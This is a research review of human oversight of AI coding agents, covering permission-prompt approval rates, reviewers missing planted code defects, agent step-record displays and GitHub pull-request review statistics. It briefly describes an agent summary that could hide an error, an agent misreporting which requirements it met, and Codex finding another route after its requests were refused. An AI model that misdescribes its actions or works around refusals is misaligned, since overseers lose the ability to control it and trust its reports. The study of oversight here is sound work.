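| Model filter | 44 | An AI model lets some actions run and asks the user about the rest | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Users' own rules | 35 | The user sets four rules beforehand, and the assistant follows them | 10.9 | About 40% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

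Participants who were asked to approve each action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false rejection rate of 5.9%. Their $d'$ was about 1.8, so they could tell necessary actions from overreaching ones fairly well. The completion rate was 96.9% with the model filter and also high with users' own rules, so the differences in overreach don't come from one group refusing far more actions overall.

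The model filter's decisions were made before the study and were the same for every participant. It sent ten actions to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users approved 46% of those seven. The difference of about six percentage points between this design and asking users to approve every action could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

People caught no larger a share of overreaching actions when a filter removed eight harmless prompts than when they had to approve every action, even though the filter raised overreach from 39% of prompts to 70%. They also spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, perhaps because the remaining actions took more thought. Yan's participants saw only a handful of prompts and were not short of attention, so this result is weak evidence of how a filter would affect someone who answers hundreds.

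### Why users' own rules did worst

In the third design, participants set one rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could tell the assistant to act automatically, ask first, or never take that kind of action. Five necessary actions belonged to none of the categories and always ran.

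Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most overreach therefore came back to them as a prompt. The 35 participants faced 245 such actions in total:

| Rule | Actions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | Participants approved 133 and refused 66 |
| Never | 31 | The assistant did not take them |
| Allow | 15 | The assistant took them without asking |

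People approved 133 of the 148 harmful actions that went ahead, or about 90%, so the rules let few through. It is unclear why participants approved 67% of the overreach prompts, compared with 40% among those asked to approve every action. The group with the 67% rate also had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions.

| Action beyond the request | Approve every action | Model filter | Users' own rules, when asked |
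|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

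Part of the difference in approvals comes from who saw the prompts. Cautious participants who chose "never" for private information received no prompt about their bank transactions, so they don't appear in the last column. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 40% of overreach blocked in the third group already includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

Yan's data can't show why these participants were more willing to approve. One guess is that setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, so they took a prompt as a sign that the assistant was behaving properly. Participants felt about equally in control in all three designs, which suggests that they did not notice the weaker protection.

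"Ask" is a natural choice for someone who doesn't know what the agent will try to do. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the $35 airport ride that the trip required, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Both actions involving private information went too far, so a "never" rule there would have had no downside. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category because they could not know this in advance.

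The comparison is weaker because not everyone in it was randomly assigned. Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group because it was smaller. These later recruits made up 19 of the group's 35 people. In the original random sample, the 16 people in the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve every action, compared with 20 points less in the full sample. The extra recruits therefore did not create the result. The difference between the rules group and the model filter group is less certain, because it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

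Some approvals may not have been mistakes. A traveller who sees an offer of $12 insurance might decide to buy it, and nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport. Excluding that call, the catch rate among people asked to approve every action would be about 68%. But other approvals contradicted what participants had said before the task, when they were asked how the assistant should handle eight example situations. In the group with rules, 56 overreach prompts concerned an action the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

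### Why 13.6% and 59.6% are so far apart

The two experiments differ in at least six ways that could affect the catch rate.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved every action |
|---|---|---|
| Bad prompts | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt described | A command | The action, in a plain sentence |
| The person's task | A coding study | Judging what the assistant did |
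| Hints about what might go wrong | None | Five questions about unrequested actions |
| Session | More than 50 prompts for some testers | 18 prompts in about 11 minutes |
| People | Testers whom a chart from Anthropic describes as paid developers | People outside the software industry |

No study has varied these factors together, so any division of the gap between them is interpretation. The figures do allow some rough limits.

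Session length probably explains little of the gap between the two results. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of harmful actions, more than 40 percentage points below Yan's figure.

Prevalence could explain much more. A tester who had approved dozens of harmless commands had good reason to expect another one, whereas more than a third of Yan's prompts deserved a refusal. The prevalence effect mainly raises the threshold for refusing. If the testers had the same $d'$ of 1.8 as Yan's participants, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean they refused about 0.2% of harmless prompts, or one in 500. Testers who wanted to finish a task may have refused that rarely. If they refused harmless prompts more often, they were also worse than Yan's participants at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which a higher threshold can't explain.

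The wording of the prompts is one thing that could have made people worse at stopping harmful actions. Readers can easily understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but they have to work out what a command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while file edits come with richer displays such as diffs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

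Almost anyone would refuse the faulty deletion command if it came with a plain description, such as "Delete every customer who has logged in since December 2024". But an AI model would probably have to write the description, and it would conceal the mistake if it wrote "Delete inactive customers", which repeats the user's intention instead of saying what the command would do.

Yan's instructions may have mattered as much as the wording. They told participants that their job was to make decisions about the assistant's actions, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers during their task. In the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, a short instruction to look for security problems raised the catch rate by almost as much as the gap between these two studies, although participants in that experiment reviewed diffs rather than permission prompts.

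Yan's eight questions before the task probably worked as a further hint. Five described an assistant doing something the user had not asked for: buying an extra, posting in public, deleting an old record, looking through financial accounts and reading private messages. Six of the seven overreach actions closely matched one of these. The exception was the call to the airport, which 88% approved. This is consistent with the questions acting as a hint, but the call was also the most harmless of the seven actions, which could explain its approval rate instead.

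So neither figure is a good estimate of how often people stop harmful actions at work. Anthropic's is closer in most respects, because coding agents show commands to people who are busy with something else, and bad actions are rare. Its main weakness is that the testers would have lost nothing by approving a harmful action.

### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed others about patterns from the interviews. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Some looked only for one detail, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). One interviewee objected that reading everything defeats the purpose of an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

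Most said they save their attention for requests that look risky. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. A majority (61.7%) said they would never give an agent sensitive data, 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights, and 23.4% would never let it delete files. If a deletion was justified, one interviewee preferred to do it personally.

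People who followed these rules consistently should stop many clearly dangerous commands, but Anthropic's testers mostly didn't stop them. The testers were a different group of people, and they may have relaxed because the environment was safe. People also have to notice that a request is risky before they can give it more attention, and someone clicking through familiar prompts may not notice. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described generating code, testing it and shipping it without reading anything.

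*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. For any single type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, so developers seem somewhat more careful where the risk is greater.

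Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they approve. Some developers may also have learned of a problem through their own careless approvals. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions without close review more than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

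All these figures are self-reports from volunteers, who may overstate how carefully they read. Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of the 583 responses they received, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

Refusing a prompt doesn't always stop the action, although a refusal counted as a success in both experiments. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued with another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. An agent that finds a safer method is doing what its designers intended, but a person who refuses to let it delete a table may not want it to empty the table row by row either.

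Developers who read an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its permission prompts as carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could be due to chance. Those who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands. The others may be counting on catching mistakes in the finished code, but that is too late for a command that has already run.

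## Do people find the errors in work that an agent has already finished?

Coding agents often edit files, run tests and report back before the user looks at anything. The edits are already in place by then, so the user decides only whether to hand the work on. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 rarely watched an agent while it ran, did most of their checking afterwards, and often took passing tests as proof that the code was right. One explained that test results are easier to review than code. But tests can miss errors. A test that checked only whether the customer deletion ran without an error message would pass with either comparison sign.

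### Wrong code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors that the supplied automatic tests could not detect. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, edit it, run it with their own inputs or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass the tests before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing did not guarantee correct code.

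The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and visibly failed the checks in another, with a comment describing the problem. In the third, the code had a hidden defect that broke a requirement but passed the checks. Everyone submitted work the same way, so the study describes how people review finished code in one interface and doesn't compare levels of acceptance effort.

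Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, a catch rate of 39%.

| Task | Hidden defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BILLING: total each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 minutes |
| TAGS: merge class tags that differ only in capitals | Separates them again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 minutes |
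| WAITLIST: queue members by when they joined | Uses a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 minutes |
| EQUIPMENT: show each machine's current status | Uses the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 minutes |
| ATTENDANCE: list who attended each class | Leaves out members who have already attended another class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 minutes |
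| CONFLICTS: merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 minutes |

Only one person fixed the defect in CONFLICTS, a `<=` that should have been `<`. The error is about as small as the wrong sign in the deletion command.

People who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

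The 39% could be too high or too low as an estimate for real work. The agent's first version was wrong in two of every three tasks, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most programmers do. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. The researchers also don't report a false rejection rate, which would show how often participants broke code that was already correct.

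### Where the checking failed

The agent's code in BILLING has a hidden defect that makes it ignore refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. If a gym charges a member $50 and then refunds the $50, the member's total should be zero, but the code returns $50. A reviewer could find this defect by reading the code closely or by testing a charge together with a refund.

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test inputs and edits to trace how far each review got. The table covers the 43 defects that participants missed across all six tasks, with BILLING as the example.

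| Where the review fell short | Missed defects | What this would look like in BILLING |
|---|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 | Handing in the code as soon as it passes |
| Only general checks | 23 | Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" the code |
| A check for some other problem | 5 | Trying a cancelled charge, which the code handles correctly |
| Revealing evidence, misread | 5 | Trying a $50 charge with a $50 refund and accepting a total of $50 |
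| Defect noticed but not fixed | 4 | Realising that the total should be zero, but handing in code that still gets it wrong |

In 37 of the 43 misses, the participant had done more checking than the interface required. A rule requiring one more check of any kind would have changed little for them, because they had already done one. In 23 cases they never chose a check aimed at a particular requirement, and in nine they had evidence of the defect but still handed in faulty code. Participants fixed 28 defects, and they found 26 of these through a check aimed at something that could go wrong in that task.

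The boundaries between these groups are uncertain. A second researcher classified a sample of the messages and test inputs and agreed with the first on 75% of them. Reading code silently leaves little trace in a log, so a review that looks superficial may have involved some careful thought.

The same distinction applies to the deletion command. Running it on a copy of the database and seeing whether it finishes is a general check. Looking up a customer who logged in last week is a targeted check, because the command should not have deleted that customer.

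Targeted checking became more common in the second round. Between rounds, participants learned whether their first three solutions were right, and the catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do an extra check (92%, then 91%), but the share of reviews that produced revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which the participant recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain part of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion may have worked much like the instruction to look for security flaws in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

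### After a visible failure

A failed check might also make people more careful with the next piece of work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly prompts closer checking and that one success may be enough to end it.

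This is weak evidence because the 11 tasks came from just six people and differed greatly in difficulty. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they still call it suggestive.

The 9% is also lower than their explanation predicts. Participants fixed 14 of 36 hidden defects (39%) when the defect came before that round's visible failure, so if the effect of a failure wore off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%. A correct result might make people less careful than they were at the start, but six people who happened to miss a lot would produce the same figure. The 39% baseline is also imperfect, because about half of those 36 tasks were in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first. The article gives a catch rate of 40% for all hidden defects that followed a visible failure, but 13 of 35 is 37%.

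### Confidence and activity are poor signs of a good review

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. They were only slightly more confident when they fixed it, so confidence was a weak warning sign. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones, and in the second it was 4.22 and 3.94. Learning that some of their earlier work was wrong barely lowered participants' confidence, although it may have helped them find more defects.

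*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. In it, 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a result meets a stated condition. About half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers caught only 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones, a sensitivity ($d'$) of only about 0.6. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

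Programmers who saw a comment describing the assertion were no more accurate than those who saw no comment, even when the comment was exact. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were more confident than with no comment and less accurate than with an exact one. A developer who relies on an agent's summary of its own work could have the same problem.

The time a reviewer spends is a somewhat better sign than confidence of whether they have found an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But the longer time includes repairing the code, so it is partly a result of finding the defect. In the assertion experiment, which involved no repairs, programmers still took longer to catch a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one (97 seconds).

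However, a tool could not reliably judge a review by how long it took. BILLING had the highest catch rate of the six tasks and the shortest average time. People spent two and a half minutes longer on CONFLICTS, and nearly all of them missed the defect. A fixed minimum time would have done little to help a manager identify who had checked well.

Typing speed, deletions, cursor movement, heart rate and breathing did not distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. The time spent not typing did differ, making up 62% of a task when participants fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, but the logs can't show this.

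People had some sense of when they had been careful. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work on each task. Of the 16 who fixed one hidden defect but missed the other, ten rated themselves higher on the task they got right, and only one rated themselves lower. The ratings were not useful for comparing people, because those who generally claimed to be thorough did not generally check more.

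### Clearer records of what the agent did

If reviewers don't know where to look, a better record of the agent's steps might show them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and records its steps as text and screenshots.

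In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Many found the record long and repetitive. One person saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

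The next study, which shared eight participants with the first, tested three shorter summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so these differences may only reflect how hard the errors were to find. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process can still contain a badly executed step, and a flowchart may hide it.

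For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants only had to say whether each answer was correct, so accepting one took the same effort with either display.

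When participants caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, but the study had so few participants that this difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is only two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

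People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. With the new display, people who caught a wrong answer were less confident than those who accepted one, averaging 4.2.

The checklist may have caused some of this misplaced confidence, because the researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that a requirement was met, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

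Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found much the same pattern with a display that shows live copies of the web pages an agent relied on and highlights the important parts. Their 14 participants took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the display, compared with 168 seconds with an ordinary list of links. They also became much more confident, but the improvement in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

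Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, gave 20 people a chat record of an agent's finished task, sometimes with a graph showing how data had moved from step to step. In 15 of 23 cases with the graph, participants correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task, compared with 7 of 23 without it.

| Study | Wrong work caught: old display, new display | Correct work rejected or spoiled: old display, new display | Average confidence out of 7: old display, new display |
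|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 13 of 24, 13 of 24 | 2 of 24, 0 of 24 | 4.2, 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 of 28, 19 of 28 | 3 of 28, 1 of 28 | 4.8, 6.1 |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | 7 of 23, 15 of 23 | Not measured | Not measured |

The graph helped most when the error was visible in its structure. In one task, the agent was supposed to post relevant news articles to a chat channel and save the others in a spreadsheet, but a badly worded request made it do the reverse. The graph showed the articles going to the wrong places, and five of six people caught the error, compared with one of six without the graph. In another task, the agent had treated a fictional place on a job applicant's CV as European. The graph was little help with this error, which three of six people caught, compared with two of six without the graph.

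Every task in this study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. The graph may have made people more suspicious as well as better informed. But people with the graph also answered more questions correctly about what the agent had done (82% compared with 57%), which suspicion alone wouldn't explain.

A graph with a step labelled "delete customers" would look right with either sign in the deletion command. Listing the customers the command would remove, as in the `SELECT *` test, would reveal more.

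### Would approving each step be better?

Neither *Looks Fine to Me* nor *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested whether approving an agent's work one step at a time is better than reviewing it once finished. Their main comparisons involved people judging finished work, with no group that had to approve each step. The 39% catch rate for hidden defects lies between the 13.6% and 59.6% from the two experiments on permission prompts, but the errors, tasks and people differed too much for a meaningful ranking.

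Reviewing work after the agent finishes could be better or worse than approving each edit before it takes effect. A reviewer can run finished code, and in BILLING one charge and one refund would expose the defect in seconds. Someone approving the same edit beforehand would have had to find the mistake by reading. But when review comes at the end, an early error can affect everything the agent does afterwards, and some actions can't be undone.

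A fair test would give two groups the same recorded agent sessions, some with a planted error and some without. One group would approve each edit as it appeared, and the other would see only the result. Both would have the same total time and tools. A third group could be asked for confirmation midway through the task. The test should also distinguish the person who gave the agent the task from any colleague who reviews the code later, because a colleague may not know what the agent was supposed to do.

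## How are pull requests opened by AI agents reviewed?

Merging an agent's pull request takes one click, and projects don't have to require a review first, even though a pull request looks like the most demanding way to accept an agent's work. Public GitHub projects show who commented on each pull request and when it closed, so researchers can measure how much visible review takes place.

### Merge rates and closing times

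*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to June 2025. OpenAI's Codex opened about 90% of them, although it had been available for only five weeks. The researchers looked more closely at 7,122 agent pull requests in projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and at 6,628 that people opened in the same projects. Devin and Cursor, in the table below, are coding agents from other companies.

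| Opened by | Merged | Median time to merge | Closed without merging | Median time to close unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 hours | 16.1% | 27.6 hours |
| Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 hours | 21.3% | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 hours | 32.7% | 1.8 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 hours | 21.5% | 1.1 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 hours | 48.4% | 93.9 hours |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 hours | 32.1% | 4.6 hours |

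The remaining pull requests were still open when data collection ended, which explains part of the gap in merge rates between people and agents. Nearly 30% of Copilot's pull requests were open, compared with 7% of people's. Among closed pull requests, 54% of Copilot's, 75% of Codex's and 83% of people's had been merged.

Merge rates also depend heavily on which projects a study includes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers closed pull requests in Python projects with at least 100 stars up to November 2025. People had merged 90% of the pull requests from Codex, 69% of those from Copilot and 38% of those from Devin.

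Codex's closing times stand out most because half of its merged pull requests were closed within about 18 minutes. Li, Zhang and Hassan say this speed raises doubts about how thoroughly anyone reviewed them.

### How many go unreviewed?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests from a later version of AIDev, all in projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and 23% had reviews only from AI agents. A person visibly took part in the other 16%.

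Two months later, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) reported very different results in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected the full pull request history of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than 50% of the agent pull requests that people merged had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human pull requests, which had stayed near 14%.

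| Study and sample | What counts as unreviewed | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and Hassan: popular projects, to June 2025 | No review by a person or a bot | 58.2% | 75.3% |
| Duma and colleagues: all projects with agent pull requests | No comment from a person or an AI | 61.4% | Not measured |
| Duma and colleagues: projects with both kinds | No comment from a person or an AI | 28.9% | 34.5% |
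| Duma and colleagues: projects with both kinds | No comment from a person | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: all merged pull requests, February 2026 | No review by a person | About 12% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: average across projects, whole period | No review by a person | 34.5% | 30.5% |

Much of the difference comes from timing. AIDev's pull requests date mostly from the first seven months of 2025, when the rate that Agarwal and colleagues measured was also above 50%. The 12% figure is from more than half a year later.

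The share of agents' pull requests that go unreviewed also depends on which projects are sampled. When Duma and colleagues kept only projects for which they also had human pull requests, that share fell from 61% to 29%. In the projects they left out, it was 74%. Some of those projects may belong to one person working alone with an agent, with no colleague to review the pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues sampled only projects that had pull requests from both people and agents.

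The method of averaging can also change the result. If a large project merges 900 agent pull requests and leaves 5% unreviewed, while a small one merges 100 and leaves 60% unreviewed, the combined rate is 10.5%, but the average of the two projects' rates is 32.5%. The 12% figure counts all pull requests together, so busy projects dominate it. The 34.5% figure gives every project equal weight and also includes the early months, when most agent pull requests went unreviewed. For people's pull requests, the rate hardly changed over time, so the gap between 14% and 30.5% must come almost entirely from the averaging.

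The studies also define review differently. Duma and colleagues count 69% of pull requests opened by people as having no comment from a person, while Agarwal and colleagues report 14%. Timing can't explain the gap, since the rate for pull requests opened by people was stable. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request as unreviewed if someone approved it without comment, whereas Agarwal and colleagues treat one as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion was the one who opened it.

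In mid-2025, people in many projects probably accepted agents' pull requests without reviewing them, while still reviewing each other's. By early 2026, agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to get some human attention, at least in public projects that used both. The available data therefore don't support a general claim that people review only each other's work.

### Who does the reviewing?

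The person who gave an agent its task is often the only human who discusses its pull request. In the average project that Agarwal and colleagues studied, this was true of 40.1% of merged agent pull requests. When people wrote the pull requests themselves, the author was the only human in the discussion in 21.5% of cases. Someone else took part in about 25% of agents' pull requests and 48% of those written by people.

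Whether this means less independent review depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who gave it the task counts as an independent reviewer, and about 65% of agents' pull requests had at least one. If the agent is a tool, that person is checking their own work, and only 25% of the pull requests had an independent reviewer.

A colleague may know less about the agent's task but has no stake in finishing it and hasn't spent an hour watching the agent solve it.

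In projects where both people and AI agents open pull requests, Duma and colleagues classified 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A person might give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after only glancing at the test results. Most of the remaining comments fell into a broad category that included both detailed criticism and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a comment doesn't guarantee that anyone read the code.

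### What a fast merge can mean

Agents' pull requests are still merged faster than people's, but the relative gap has narrowed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026, while the median for people's pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. Half of the agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of people's.

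A pull request may be merged quickly because nobody read it or because there was little to read. In the AIDev sample of popular projects, about 30% of Codex's pull requests were for documentation or tests, compared with 11% of those opened by people. Correcting a sentence in a manual takes about a minute to review and can't cause data loss.

Projects also seem to choose which agent changes to leave unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' test changes were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. It makes sense to focus review on code that customers will run, but a faulty test can let later errors through.

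Some developers review an agent's changes in an editor and ask for corrections before opening a pull request, so they may reasonably merge it straight away. Copilot opens the pull request before writing the code, which took it a median of 12.8 minutes in AIDev, so its time to merge includes time when there was nothing finished to review. The difference between Codex's time to merge of 18 minutes and Copilot's of 17 hours is therefore weak evidence of which agent's work people read more carefully.

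Eighteen minutes is not necessarily too short for a review. In the planted-defect experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, so 18 minutes would allow a similar look at two files. A long delay may be almost entirely time spent waiting for someone to open the pull request's page.

### Do reviewers become more lenient?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

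Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation. They particularly emphasize a correlation of −0.56 between the change in a reviewer's approval rate and the change in how much the reviewer commented. They argue that if reviewers had merely learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

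The correlation can't clearly separate these explanations. A reviewer who finds fewer faults will write fewer comments and approve more often, even if they read every line. Better code would produce the same pattern as careless reading, and all four agents in the main analysis received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two increase together for any one person, so they are hard to tell apart.

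Agarwal and colleagues say this result is the opposite of their own. Both could be right, because projects may review a larger share of agents' pull requests while each reviewer says less about them. The two studies also overlap by only about three months.

### No catch rate

Like other records of ordinary use, these datasets don't show what share of errors reviewers catch. Even a rejected pull request isn't necessarily faulty, since a maintainer may turn down correct code that the project doesn't want.

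Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of merged human ones and found that the agents' were no more likely to introduce bugs. This is reassuring about the merged code, but it could result from good submissions or from good review. Judging the review also requires knowing how many faulty pull requests the reviewers rejected. For example, if two projects each merged ten faulty pull requests, but agents had submitted 20 faulty ones to the first and 100 to the second, the reviewers' catch rates would be 50% and 90%.

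### Heavier review loads in companies

Review in public projects may differ from review in companies, where colleagues are paid to review each other's work and managers set deadlines. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large software company and then analysed 2,590 survey responses. Of the respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the number and pace of reviews, and 22% said easier.

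The table shows how often reviewers met particular problems, and whether they thought this had changed since AI-assisted coding began.

| Experience while reviewing | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
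| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Pull request descriptions have improved, but authors have become less able to explain their changes. Before agents, a clear description usually meant that its author understood the code. Agents can now write the description too, so reviewers lose a clue about whether anyone has checked the work. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and hearing "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another had stopped relying on a colleague's good record, because even a careful programmer might submit code they hadn't read.

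In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI reviewers could deal with low-level mistakes. For the deletion command, a reviewer with this focus might ask whether the company should delete dormant customers at all, and leave an AI reviewer or a test to check the comparison sign.

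Using AI to review code has not solved the problem of volume. About 82% of respondents had used AI in their own reviews, and most thought it made those reviews better and faster. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. The most likely reason is that people with the longest queues turn to AI for help.

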